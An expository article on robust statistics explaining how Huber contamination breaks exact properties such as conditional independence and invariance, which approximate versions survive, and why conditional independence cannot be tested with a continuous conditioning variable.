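# Why exact structural properties of models fail under small contamination, and which approximate versions survive

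## Contamination, distance and structural properties

Many results about statistical models, including machine-learned ones, state that a model has an *exact property*, meaning a structural property that holds with no error. For example, two measurements are independent given a third, or mirroring an image leaves the prediction unchanged.

Data almost never come from exactly the distribution that a structural result assumes. Some records are wrong, and others belong to a different population. Robust statistics, which took shape in the 1960s, studies how conclusions change when the assumptions are only nearly true. Its basic method, called contamination, is to replace a small fraction of the assumed distribution with an arbitrary one and work out what still holds. Equalities usually fail as soon as the fraction is above zero, but how badly they fail depends a good deal on what one chooses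 to measure.

### Huber's model

Write P for the assumed distribution, Q for any other distribution at all, and ε for a small number, the *contamination rate*. The contaminated distribution is

P′ = (1 − ε)P + εQ.

Each observation comes independently from Q with probability ε and from P otherwise, and the analyst is not told which. Q may put all its probability on one absurd value or be almost identical to P.

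Peter Huber proposed this model in 1964 for measurements that follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) except for a fraction spoiled by gross errors. Frank Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be approximately valid.

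Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, describes a 1960 paper by Tukey as apparently the first to recognise how extremely sensitive some standard procedures are to deviations that look negligible. Tukey's example took up an old dispute between Ronald Fisher and Arthur Eddington over how to measure the spread of observations. Fisher had stressed that for exactly normal data the mean absolute deviation is only 88 percent as efficient as the standard deviation, so it needs 100 observations to reach the precision that the standard deviation reaches with 88. Tukey mixed in a small fraction of observations from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation. According to Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, a contamination rate of ε = 0.0018 (as Huber later corrected it), or 18 observations in 10,000, is enough to make the mean absolute deviation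 the more efficient measure.

Real contamination is often heavier than that. Hampel considered 5 to 10 percent wrong values normal, and he mentions a spot check of medical data in a clinic that found 8 to 12 percent. These figures are half a century old and may not apply to modern datasets, but they show that the 1 percent assumed in the examples below is not excessive.

The analyst usually has to assume a value for ε, because the data do not determine it. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, note that nobody can estimate ε when Q is unspecified. For example, if half of Q is a copy of P, then a mixture with ε = 0.02 is the same distribution as a mixture with ε = 0.01 and a different Q. The analyst therefore treats ε as an assumed upper limit on the contamination.

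### How far contamination moves a distribution

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

TV(P, P′) = sup over events B of |P(B) − P′(B)|.

In Huber's model, P′(B) − P(B) = ε(Q(B) − P(B)). Since Q(B) − P(B) lies between −1 and 1, the distance between P and P′ is at most ε, whatever Q is. By the same argument, if a function f takes values between 0 and 1, its averages under P and P′ differ by at most ε. If f has no upper limit, there is no such bound, because its average under Q can be arbitrarily large.

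*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* compares distributions by ratios instead of differences. KL(P‖P′) is the average of log(P(x)/P′(x)) over observations from P. With base-2 logarithms, it is the average number of extra bits per observation needed to compress data from P with a code built for P′ instead of one built for P. KL divergence is not symmetric, and under contamination KL(P‖P′) and KL(P′‖P) differ drastically.

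Take KL(P‖P′) first. Mixing in Q can only add to (1 − ε)P, so P′(x) is at least (1 − ε)P(x) everywhere. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore at most 1/(1 − ε), and

KL(P‖P′) ≤ log(1/(1 − ε)).

At ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0145 bits. It holds with equality whenever Q puts all its probability outside the *support* of P, the set of outcomes to which P gives positive probability.

In the other direction, KL(P′‖P) averages over observations from P′, some of which come from Q. If Q gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under P, the divergence is infinite for every ε > 0. Even when P and Q have the same support, the divergence can still be very large. For example, let P be the standard normal distribution and let Q be a normal distribution with mean 1000 and standard deviation 1. Both have the whole real line as support, but at ε = 0.01, KL(P′‖P) is roughly 7,200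 bits.

A known repair is to mix a little of Q into the reference distribution as well. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2019) shows that the divergence between two mixtures of the same pair of distributions is at most log(1/(β(1 − β))), where β and 1 − β are the weights in the reference mixture. With β = 0.01, this bound is 6.7 bits, whatever Q is. However, the repair requires knowing Q, and Huber's model is meant for cases where Q is unknown.

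### Deletion, small shifts and sampling noise

Huber's model only adds contamination, so every event keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its original probability, and the adversary chooses Q without seeing the sample. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines a much stronger adversary, who inspects the n samples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. An adversary of intermediate strength can replace P with any distribution within total variation distance ε, and so can remove probability mass as well as add it, but cannot see the sample. Some authors use this intermediate model and Huber's interchangeably, but Diakonikolas and Kane point out that the total variation model is strictly stronger.

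The difference matters when the information is in rare cases. Suppose that 1 percent of a hospital's records concern a rare disease, and that only these records show how two symptoms are related. An adversary who can delete 1 percent of the records can remove all of these. Under Huber's model at the same rate, the disease records keep 99 percent of their probability, though contaminating records may be mixed in with them. The bound on KL(P‖P′) also holds only under Huber's model, because deletion can remove an outcome from the support of P′ and make that divergence infinite too.

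A different kind of change moves every observation a little, without creating outliers. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) gives the example of hospitals whose imaging techniques differ, so that each scan from one is slightly off from what another would have recorded. The natural measure of such a change is the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It can differ greatly from total variation. Rounding standard normal data to two decimals moves no value by more than 0.005, so the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.005. But the rounded values all fall in a set that has probability zero under the original distribution, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. Moving 1 percent of the same distribution to 1000 instead gives a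 total variation distance of 0.01 and a Wasserstein distance of 10. Rounding is first on Hampel's list of reasons why models are never exactly true, and Huber's model does not cover it.

Sampling noise arises even when every observation comes from P. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, writes the error of a sample median for normal data as the sum of a term of order 1/√n from sampling noise and a term of order ε from contamination, so more data reduce only the first term. In Huber's model, the number of bad points is also random. A sample of 10,000 at ε = 0.01 contains 100 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about ten.

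### Mean and median

Moving 1 percent of the standard normal distribution's probability to the value 1000 produces a distribution at total variation distance 0.01 from the original. This shifts the mean from 0 to 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1000 = 10, and practically no observations fall near 10.

The median has half of the probability below it. All the contamination lies far above it, so the new median b satisfies 0.99 × Φ(b) = 0.5, where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below b. This gives Φ(b) = 0.50505 and b ≈ 0.013. If the contaminating 1 percent were at a million instead, the mean would be 10,000 and the median would still be 0.013.

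*Bias* here means the gap between the value an estimator converges to with unlimited data and the correct value. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, derives the largest bias that contamination at rate ε can cause in the median of a standard normal distribution. It is Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), and it occurs in the case just described, with all of Q on one side. This bias is 0.14 at 10 percent contamination, 0.43 at 25 percent and 2.06 at 49 percent, and it goes to infinity as ε approaches one half. For the mean, the largest bias is infinite at any ε above zero.

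A bias of 0.013 is negligible in a small sample. With 10,000 clean observations, the sampling error of the median is about 0.0125, roughly the same size as the bias. With a million observations, the sampling error drops to 0.00125, and the bias from contamination is about ten times larger. Tukey made the same point in 1960, writing in a line that Huber quotes that "the problem is a large sample problem."

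An estimator's *breakdown point* is the fraction of bad data at which it can go arbitrarily wrong. Loh defines it on a finite dataset, in terms of how many of the n points one can change while the estimate stays within some finite range. That number is zero for the mean and just under half of n for the median. Huber compared the idea to how large a disturbance a bridge can take before it gives way. An estimator can be inaccurate well before it breaks down. At 49 percent contamination, the median has not broken down, but it can be off by two standard deviations. Huber considered it just as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50 percent as to use procedures whose breakdown point is below 5 percent.

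For small ε, a third quantity is often more informative. The *influence function* is the rate at which an estimate moves as one begins to add contamination at a point x. For the mean of the standard normal distribution it equals x, so it is unbounded. For the median it is 1.25 for any x above the centre and −1.25 for any x below. Multiplying 1.25 by ε = 0.01 gives a predicted shift in the median of 0.0125, against an exact value of 0.0127. The prediction becomes less accurate as ε grows, and at ε = 0.125, a quarter of the way to breakdown, the predicted shift is 0.157 and the exact shift is 0.180.

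### Conditional independence and invariance

Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary go together, because older children have larger feet and know more words. Among children of exactly the same age the link disappears, supposing that age was the only thing behind it. Shoe size and vocabulary are then *conditionally independent* given age. In general A and B are conditionally independent given C if

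P(a, b | c) = P(a | c) · P(b | c)

for all values a and b, and for every value c that can occur. Once one knows C, learning A gives no further help in predicting B.

*Conditional mutual information* measures how far this fails. It is the average over all three variables

I(A; B | C) = E[ log₂ ( P(a, b | c) / (P(a | c) P(b | c)) ) ],

which is the KL divergence from the true joint distribution of A and B to the one they would have if they were independent, averaged over C. It is zero exactly when A and B are conditionally independent given C. If A and B are two copies of a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with C, it equals one bit. A number of this sort, zero when an exact property holds and positive otherwise, is a *defect*, and the statement that the defect is at most some stated size is an *approximate property*.

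A function f is *invariant* under a set of transformations if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation t in the set. The total on a supermarket receipt is invariant under reordering, since it is the same whatever order the cashier scans the goods in. An image classifier that gives a photograph and its mirror image the same label is invariant under reflection. The defect can reasonably be defined in at least two ways, as the largest difference between f(t(x)) and f(x) over all inputs, or as the probability that the two differ when x is drawn from some distribution. Contamination of the inputs can change the probability but not the maximum, because the maximum doesn't depend on the distribution.

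### What exactly changes

The effect of contamination depends on whether a property belongs to a distribution, a function, or a function under a distribution. Conditional independence is a property of a data distribution, so if P is replaced by P′, the new distribution need not have it. The order-invariance of a sum is a property of a fixed function, so changing the mix of shopping baskets doesn't affect it. A classifier's error rate depends on both the function and the distribution, as does the percentage of photographs that it treats the same as their mirror images, say 99.9 percent. With the classifier held fixed, each of these is the probability of an event, so contamination at rate ε can shift it by at most ε.

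All this assumes that the function is fixed, which is true when contamination occurs in deployment, after training. Contamination of the training data, however, can change the function. It is also sometimes deliberate, and Kamath counts data poisoning, in which someone plants bad examples in a training set, among its malicious sources.

In the running example, a monitor learns the usual level of a sensor by averaging past readings, and raises an alarm when a new reading is more than 3 away from that level. Clean readings follow the standard normal distribution. After training on clean readings, the monitor has learned a level of 0 and raises an alarm on 0.27 percent of them. If 1 percent of the readings in deployment are 1000, the alarm rate rises to 1.27 percent, a change of no more than ε, and the additional alarms are all on the bad readings, as they should be.

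If the same 1 percent is in the training data instead, the monitor's estimate of the usual level becomes 10, and it raises an alarm on practically every normal reading. A small total variation distance doesn't limit the alarm rate here, because the contamination affects the monitor through the mean, which can change a lot even when that distance is small. If the monitor used the median, the level would be 0.013 and the alarm rate on normal readings would still be 0.27 percent to two decimals.

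A model that learned its invariances from examples can lose them in the same way if its training data is contaminated. But if a model adds up its inputs by construction, it stays invariant to their order, whatever data it is trained on.

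## How a small mixture breaks an exact property

An exact property is an equation, and one can write the equation as D(P) = 0, where D is the defect. For "these two variables are independent", D can be their *mutual information*, which is conditional mutual information with nothing to condition on. For "this valve never opens under pressure", D can be the probability that it does. The effect of contamination is then how large D becomes when an adversary picks the worst possible Q:

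ω(ε) = sup over distributions Q of D((1 − ε)P + εQ).

By assumption ω(0) = 0. Whether the property has a useful approximate version depends on what ω does just above zero.

### Maximum bias and the modulus of continuity

If D is the size of an estimator's bias, ω(ε) is its *maximum bias*, which for the median of standard normal data is 0.0127 at ε = 0.01. No estimator can do better. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −0.0127 and 0.0127 have a total variation distance of 0.0101, which equals ε/(1 − ε). When the distance is no larger than this, an adversary can choose a separate Q for each distribution that makes the two mixtures identical. Any estimator must then give the same answer for both distributions, and that answer will be off by at least 0.0127 for one of them.

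Huber proved in 1964 that the median is optimal in this sense. *Min-Max Bias Robust M-Estimates of Scale* (Martin and Zamar, 1986) extends his analysis to estimates of scale. For exponentially distributed data, one such estimate is the median divided by 0.693. It can be 17 percent too high or 15 percent too low at 10 percent contamination, and 159 percent too high or 74 percent too low at 40 percent.

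The argument about the two normal distributions compares two clean distributions that contamination can make indistinguishable. David Donoho and Richard Liu built a general theory on such comparisons in the 1980s. Following them, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, define the *modulus of continuity* as the largest loss L between two members of an assumed family G that lie within total variation distance 2ε of each other:

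m(G, 2ε) = sup { L(P₁, P₂) : P₁ and P₂ in G, TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ 2ε }.

The factor of 2 comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose the analyst picks the member of G closest to the contaminated distribution. The true distribution is in G and within ε of the contaminated one, so the analyst's choice is also within ε of the contaminated one. The choice and the true distribution are therefore within 2ε of each other, and the analyst's error is at most the modulus.

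The size of the modulus depends heavily on G. Suppose the aim is to estimate a mean at ε = 0.01. If G contains only normal distributions with standard deviation 1, the modulus is 0.050. Zhu and colleagues use a much larger family, the distributions whose mean hardly moves when one deletes any small fraction of the probability. Deleting 2 percent of a standard normal distribution moves its mean by at most 0.049. If G contains every distribution whose mean moves no more than that when one deletes 2 percent, the modulus is at most twice as much, 0.099. If G contains every distribution, the modulus is infinite.

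The modulus also sets a lower bound on the error that more data cannot reduce. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2017) shows that, for several classes of covariance matrix, the best achievable error is, up to constants, the larger of the best error on clean data and a modulus of this kind.

### Growth, jumps, size and margins

Many defects grow continuously from zero, but at very different rates. The probability of an event that never happens under P rises to at most ε. If Y is an exact copy of a fair bit X, a natural measure of the defect is the *conditional entropy* H(Y|X), the average number of bits needed to specify Y once X is known. It rises from zero to 0.081 bits if Y is the opposite of X in 1 percent of cases. The same contamination rate can leave two independent fair bits with a mutual information of only 0.00007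 bits, as calculated below. For small ε, the three defects grow like ε, ε log(1/ε) and ε², respectively. The entropy grows fastest because P gives the outcome Y ≠ X probability zero, where entropy is steepest.

Other defects appear all at once instead of growing gradually with ε. "The valve never opens under pressure" is either true or false, and if Q includes such an opening, any ε above zero makes it false. The same goes for "Y is a function of X". This matters when somebody has relied on the word "never", such as a programmer who wrote no code to handle the case that was supposed to be impossible.

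A small mixture can also make conditional dependence jump, if the dependence is measured separately at each value of the conditioning variable. Under P, let C take the values 0 to 9, and let A and B be fair bits that are independent given C. Under Q, let C always equal 10, and let B be a copy of the fair bit A. Conditional mutual information averages over C, so at ε = 0.01 it is 0.01 × 1 bit = 0.01 bits. But the largest mutual information at any single value of C is 1 bit for every ε > 0.

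A jump can occur even when the clean model gives every outcome some probability, as a Poisson model does for the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (Welz, 2024) shows that for such models the worst-case KL divergence from the contaminated distribution to the clean one is infinite at every ε above zero, because the adversary can place the contamination on ever rarer counts. With finitely many outcomes, the worst case is finite but depends on the probability of the rarest outcome. If that probability is one in a million, the divergence at ε = 0.01 can reach 0.12 bits.

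Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, amounts to minimising this divergence. Welz studies an alternative in which, once an outcome's observed frequency exceeds its predicted frequency by a set ratio, its contribution grows only in proportion to the observed frequency. With that ratio at 1.6, the worst case for the Poisson model at ε = 0.01 drops from infinity to about 0.007 bits. Both defects measure departure from the same property, that the data follow the model.

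Some defects stay finite for any given problem but grow with the size of the variables. For example, the shift in a mean is ε times the distance to the contaminating value. Defects can also grow with the number of variables. Suppose each observation consists of p independent standard normal measurements, and the analyst takes the median of each separately. At ε = 0.01, an adversary can shift every median by 0.0127, for a total distance of 0.0127√p, or 1.27 when p = 10,000. Chen and colleagues prove that Tukey's multivariate median avoids the factor √p. However, this sort of robustness can require a lot of computation, and they recommend their own related estimators for covariance matrices only up to about ten dimensions.

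Finally, a property may hold with a *margin*. With a learned level of 0 and a threshold of 3, the sensor monitor raises an alarm at a reading of 4 with a margin of 1. If the monitor learns the level as a median, silencing the alarm requires shifting that median by at least 1, which takes contamination of about 41 percent of the training data. If it learns the level as a mean, 1 percent of training readings at 400 is enough.

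Arbitrarily small contamination can break exact independence, but removing dependence takes a minimum amount. Two fair bits that agree 60 percent of the time, for example, have a mutual information of 0.029 bits. To make them independent, an adversary has to add enough disagreeing pairs to bring agreement down to 50 percent, which requires a contamination rate of ε = 1/6. Below that rate the bits stay dependent, whatever the contaminating distribution Q is.

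Margins also make it possible to tell hypotheses apart. In their general decision theory for Huber's model, Chen and colleagues analyse a test between two distributions P₀ and P₁ that looks only at the event on which the two differ most, and picks the one whose predicted probability is closer to the observed frequency. Contamination shifts the probability of that event by at most ε, so the test works if the two predictions are more than 2ε apart. The sum of the two worst-case error probabilities is then at most

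4 exp(−n(TV(P₀, P₁) − 2ε)²/2).

With a distance of 0.1, ε = 0.01 and 2,000 observations, this is 0.7 percent. The test works without a value for ε.

### Why mixtures of independent distributions are dependent

Contamination links A and B just as mixing age groups links shoe size and vocabulary. The value of A is a clue to whether the observation came from P or Q, which is in turn a clue to B.

If A and B are independent under P and also under Q, multiplying out the mixture gives

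P′(a, b) − P′(a)P′(b) = ε(1 − ε) · (Q(a) − P(a)) · (Q(b) − P(b)).

The right-hand side is zero for all a and b only if A or B has the same distribution under Q as under P. So if a faulty sensor sticks at one value of A while B keeps its usual distribution, A and B remain independent. In nearly every other case, they are dependent in the mixture.

Suppose A and B are independent fair bits, and Q, which always gives (1, 1), makes up 1 percent of the mixture. Each bracket is then plus or minus 0.5, so the difference is ±0.01 × 0.99 × 0.25 = ±0.002475 for each of the four outcomes. For example, P′(1, 1) is 0.2575, whereas independence would make it 0.505 × 0.505 ≈ 0.2550.

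For small differences d, mutual information is approximately the sum of d²/(P′(a)P′(b)) over all outcomes, divided by 2 ln 2. The four products are all close to 0.25, so

I(A; B) ≈ (4 × 0.002475² / 0.25) / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.00007 bits.

Since d is proportional to ε, the information is proportional to ε². Halving the contamination rate divides it by four.

### Long strings

Let A be a random string of 1,000 fair bits. In 99 percent of cases B is another such string, independent of A, and in 1 percent of cases B is a copy of A. Each string on its own is still uniformly distributed, so independence would give every pair the probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Pairs of different strings have 0.99 times that probability. A pair of identical strings has a probability of about 0.01 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is larger than 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ by a factor of 0.01 × 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Mutual information is the average logarithm of these ratios:

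I(A; B) ≈ 0.99 × log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 × (1000 + log₂ 0.01) ≈ −0.014 + 9.934 ≈ 9.9 bits.

The same calculation works for any length. In every row of the table, B is a copy of A 1 percent of the time.

| Length of each string | Mutual information | Per bit of length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.00007 bits | 0.00007 |
| 10 bits | 0.024 bits | 0.0024 |
| 100 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.0092 |
| 1,000 bits | 9.9 bits | 0.0099 |

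The information per bit of length never exceeds ε, so the defect looks small when reported as a fraction of its maximum. Whether that fraction is the right measure depends on the use. If A is a secret key and B is what an eavesdropper receives, the eavesdropper has the whole key in one case out of a hundred, even though a leak of 9.9 bits out of 1,000 looks minor.

### A bound for finite alphabets

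These two examples lie near opposite ends of a general bound. Suppose that A and B are independent given C under P, and let m be the number of values that A can take or the number that B can take, whichever is smaller. Then for any Q,

I(A; B | C) under P′ ≤ ε log₂ m + h(ε),

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

To prove this, let S be a hidden label that records whether an observation came from P or Q. Knowing S as well as B cannot reduce the information about A, so I(A; B | C) is at most I(A; S | C) + I(A; B | C, S). The first term is at most the entropy of S, which is h(ε). The second is zero for observations from P and at most log₂ m for observations from Q, which are a fraction ε of the total.

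At ε = 0.01, h(ε) is 0.081. For the 1,000-bit strings, the bound is 10.08 bits, close to the true 9.92. For single bits, it is 0.091 bits, more than a thousand times the 0.00007 found above, because P was a pair of fair bits. If both bits are always 0 under P, they are trivially independent, and moving 1 percent of the probability to (1, 1) gives them 0.081 bits of mutual information.

Shirokov (2015), in *Tight continuity bounds for the quantum conditional mutual information*, proves a two-sided version that also covers quantum systems. The conditional mutual information of a mixture differs from the weighted average of its two components by at most h(ε). For the strings, the weighted average is 0.01 × 1000 = 10 bits, so the true value is within 0.081 bits of 10. A second bound covers changes that remove probability as well as add it. If the variables are classical and the total variation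 distance is ε, the conditional mutual information changes by at most ε log₂ m + 2g(ε), where g(ε) = (1 + ε) log₂(1 + ε) − ε log₂ ε. For the strings, this bound is 10.16 bits.

Another route goes through conditional entropy. Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, show that if two distributions lie within total variation distance ε, with ε at most 1 − 1/k, their values of H(A|C) differ by at most

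ε log₂(k − 1) + h(ε),

where k is the number of values of A. Some pairs of distributions reach this limit, so nobody can improve it. *Sharp continuity of quantum conditional entropy* (2026) gives a different proof of the same bound. Since I(A; B | C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B, C), applying it twice bounds conditional mutual information as well, though for long strings the result is about twice as large as Shirokov's.

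None of these bounds depends on how many values C can take, which is useful because C is often the largest variable in the problem. *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* (2026) writes conditional mutual information as a combination of four ordinary entropies and bounds each one. This proves continuity, which is enough for the paper's argument, but all four entropies include C, so their bounds grow with the number of values C can take. If A and B are single bits and C is a 1,000-bit string, the four bounds at a distance of 0.01 add up to at least 40 bits, although the conditional mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit.

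### What fails on infinite alphabets

If A and B can both take infinitely many values, as with text of unlimited length, log₂ m is infinite and the bound gives no limit. A better proof could not fix this, because the adversary can make the shared information as large as desired. By Shirokov's inequality, contamination in which A and B share I bits of information leaves at least εI − h(ε) bits in the mixture. At ε = 0.01, for example, copied strings of a million bits leave almost 10,000 bits. So ω(ε) is infinite for every ε above zero.

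Mutual information need not vanish even when the contamination rate shrinks to zero. If an adversary copies strings of k bits at a rate of 1/k, the total variation distance from independence goes to zero as k grows, but the mutual information approaches 1 bit. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) credits Siu-Wai Ho and Raymond Yeung with the proof that Shannon's information measures are discontinuous in this way, and *Directed Information on Abstract Spaces* (2013) includes conditional mutual information among the discontinuous measures. *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling* (2012) states that, on a countably infinite alphabet, the total variation distance between two distributions alone implies nothing about the difference between their entropies.

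The problem is worse for continuous variables, where a small mixture can make mutual information infinite. Let A and B be independent normal measurements, except that in 1 percent of cases B is an exact copy of A. Then A = B has probability 0.01, but it would have probability zero if the variables were independent, so their mutual information is infinite. *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) proves the same for any continuous variable that is a function of another. Rounding the measurements makes the mutual information finite, but its value then depends mostly on how finely they are rounded. For standard normal measurements, it is roughly 0.015 bits at two decimal places and 0.27 bits at ten.

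An extra assumption can restore continuity. *From Classical to Quantum* (2021) proves a bound for entropy on countably infinite alphabets when the mean of the variables is limited. The larger the values, the less probability an adversary can move to them without exceeding that limit.

Continuity also survives in one direction without any extra assumption. Shirokov notes that mutual information is *lower semicontinuous*: a small enough change can add a great deal of information but cannot suddenly remove much. Similarly, Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, cite a theorem by Steffen Lauritzen that if a sequence of conditionally independent distributions converges in total variation, its limit is conditionally independent too. It follows that every dependent distribution has some margin, even on an infinite alphabet. (This holds for total variation.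 If every value may shift slightly, as in rounding, the theorem fails, with consequences for whether anyone can test conditional independence from samples.)

### The measure-zero argument

A quicker argument for dismissing exact properties is that no real distribution has them, so it doesn't matter what contamination does to them. The joint distribution of two bits has three free numbers, so the possible distributions fill a solid region. The independent ones satisfy P(0, 0)P(1, 1) = P(0, 1)P(1, 0), which describes a surface inside that region. A surface has zero volume (*Lebesgue measure* zero), so a distribution picked at random from the region has zero probability of being independent.

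The argument is used mainly in causal inference, where researchers draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and work out which conditional independences the graph implies. *Faithfulness* is the assumption that the data contain no others. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) calls the measure-zero result perhaps the most powerful and frequently used defence of this assumption. *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (2013) proves the result for discrete variables. Each additional independence requires the parameters to solve a non-trivial polynomial equation, and the solutions of such an equation have measure zero. Boeken and colleagues extend the idea to networks with no restriction on the type of distribution. Volume can't be used there, so they show that the unfaithful distributions are *nowhere dense*, which means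 roughly that they don't fill any neighbourhood, however small.

These theorems are correct, but they don't support the general dismissal, because they concern only the independences that a graph does *not* imply. The independences it does imply hold for every setting of the parameters, so they have probability one within the same parameter space. Whether a property has measure zero therefore depends on what we assume is drawn at random. If an engineer gives two servers separate random number generators, their outputs are independent by design, and their joint distribution wasn't drawn at random from all possible ones. A sum is also order-invariant by construction, although functions with that property are vanishingly rare among all functions.

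Systems can even be designed to produce the cancellations that faithfulness rules out. Boeken and colleagues mention a thermostat that responds to cold air from an open window by turning up the heating just enough to compensate. The room temperature is then independent of the window, even though the window affects it. Such a balance would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but a thermostat is built to produce it. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) argues that control systems violate faithfulness robustly. However, a real thermostat compensates only approximately, so this is better evidence for very small dependences than for exact independence.

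Physical laws can also force exact equalities, without any tuning of parameters. The current into a capacitor is proportional to the rate of change of its voltage V, and the average of V · dV/dt is half the rate of change of the average of V². If the voltage fluctuates with a constant mean and variance, the average of V² is constant, so the correlation between voltage and current is exactly zero, even though one determines the other over time.

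Neither design nor physics can guarantee exact independence in the recorded data. If 1 percent of the voltage readings are wrong, their correlation with the current will usually not be exactly zero. The measure-zero argument is therefore right about real datasets, where a claim of exact independence is nearly always false. But few users need the exact claim. An approximate claim, such as "these variables share at most 0.01 bits of information", is an inequality and can hold with a margin. Suppose that two fair bits agree with probability q, and that q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that the bits are exactly independent is zero, but the probability that they share at most 0.01 bits of information is about 12 percent.

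Parameter values close to an exact property can also cause problems. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) studies how much of the parameter space lies close to a violation of faithfulness. In its simplest example, X₁ affects X₃ directly with strength a₁₃, and also through X₂ with strengths a₁₂ and a₂₃. The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃, which is zero when the two routes cancel. If each strength is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, exact cancellation has probability zero, but the correlation is below 0.01 in size about 1.1 percent of the time.

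That is one of six conditional and unconditional correlations that have to stay away from zero when there are three variables. With ten variables and an arrow between every pair, there are 11,520. Uhler and colleagues found that the share of parameter settings with at least one near-violation can be surprisingly large even in small, sparse graphs, and even when the threshold for a near-violation is as low as 0.01. Near-violations are enough to cause errors in practice, because it takes tens of thousands of observations to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero.

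## Whether conditional independence can be tested

A large enough sample can distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero, but more data may not help when testing for conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2019) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if the conditioning variable is continuous, no sample is large enough to test for conditional independence without further assumptions.

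### Level and power

A statistical test uses n observations to either reject or not reject a *null hypothesis*. The null hypothesis here is that A and B are conditionally independent given C, and the *alternatives* are all the distributions for which they are not. A test has *level* α if it rejects with probability at most α under every distribution in the null hypothesis. Its *power* against a given alternative is the probability that it rejects when the data come from that alternative. A test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5 percent of the time has level 5 percent and power 5 percent against every alternative, so a useful test at that level must have power above 5 percent against at least one alternative.

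The definition of level requires the bound on false rejections to hold for every null distribution at the same sample size. Some tests guarantee only that, for each null distribution, the rate of false rejections eventually falls to α as n grows. The sample size required can vary without limit across distributions. An analyst with 1,000 observations then has no guarantee that the rate is near α, because the true distribution may be one that requires a million observations.

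For ordinary independence, a permutation test has exact level at any sample size. The analyst shuffles the values of B among the records many times and measures the dependence each time. If A and B are independent, the real order is as likely as any shuffled one, so the dependence in the real data ranks in the top 5 percent at most 5 percent of the time. If C takes only a few values, the analyst can test conditional independence by shuffling B only among records with the same value of C. But if C is continuous, no two records share a value, so this shuffling is impossible.

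Grouping nearby values of C doesn't solve the problem. Among children aged between seven and eight, the older ones still have slightly larger feet and know slightly more words. Shoe size and vocabulary are therefore dependent within the group, even if they are independent given exact age.

### Hiding one variable in the digits of another

Shah and Peters take as the null hypothesis all conditionally independent distributions that have a density. They prove that any test of this hypothesis with level α has power at most α against every alternative that has a density. This holds for every sample size n, even if all the variables are bounded. Only C has to be continuous. If B labels which of two environments an observation comes from, the theorem also rules out a general test of whether A depends on C in the same way in both.

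*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of why conditional independence is hard to test. Let C be a standard normal variable, and let A and B each be the sum of C's thirtieth decimal digit and independent standard normal noise. A and B have a correlation of 0.89, and C looks irrelevant to both. Yet A and B are conditionally independent given C, because that digit is all they share.

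The proof of the theorem uses the same trick to approximate any dependent distribution by a conditionally independent one. Suppose a record has C = 0.274913… and A = 0.58…. We cut C off after six decimals, append the first two decimals of A to get 0.27491358, and then replace the remaining digits of both variables with random noise. The exact value of the new C determines the first two decimals of A, and the rest of A is noise independent of B. So A and B are now conditionally independent given C, although no value of C has moved by more than a millionth. Using more digits makes the changes in all the variables arbitrarily small.

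If a test rejects the original distribution with probability above α, and the changes are small enough, it should also reject the disguised one with probability above α. But the disguised distribution belongs to the null hypothesis, so the test doesn't have level α. This argument has a gap, because a test might check exactly the digits where the code is hidden. Shah and Peters address this by constructing a huge number of different codes and showing that any given test must fail to detect at least one of them.

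The disguise shifts every value slightly, as rounding does, so Lauritzen's theorem about limits in total variation gives no protection against it.

### Two reasons why a hypothesis can be untestable

Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved a similar impossibility in 1956 for testing whether a distribution has mean zero. Their result follows from Huber contamination. Take any distribution with mean 1 and move one millionth of its probability to the value −999,999. The mean is now zero, but a sample of 1,000 observations has a 99.9 percent chance of containing no contaminated value. The null hypothesis is therefore *dense* in total variation, meaning that every alternative has null distributions arbitrarily close to it.

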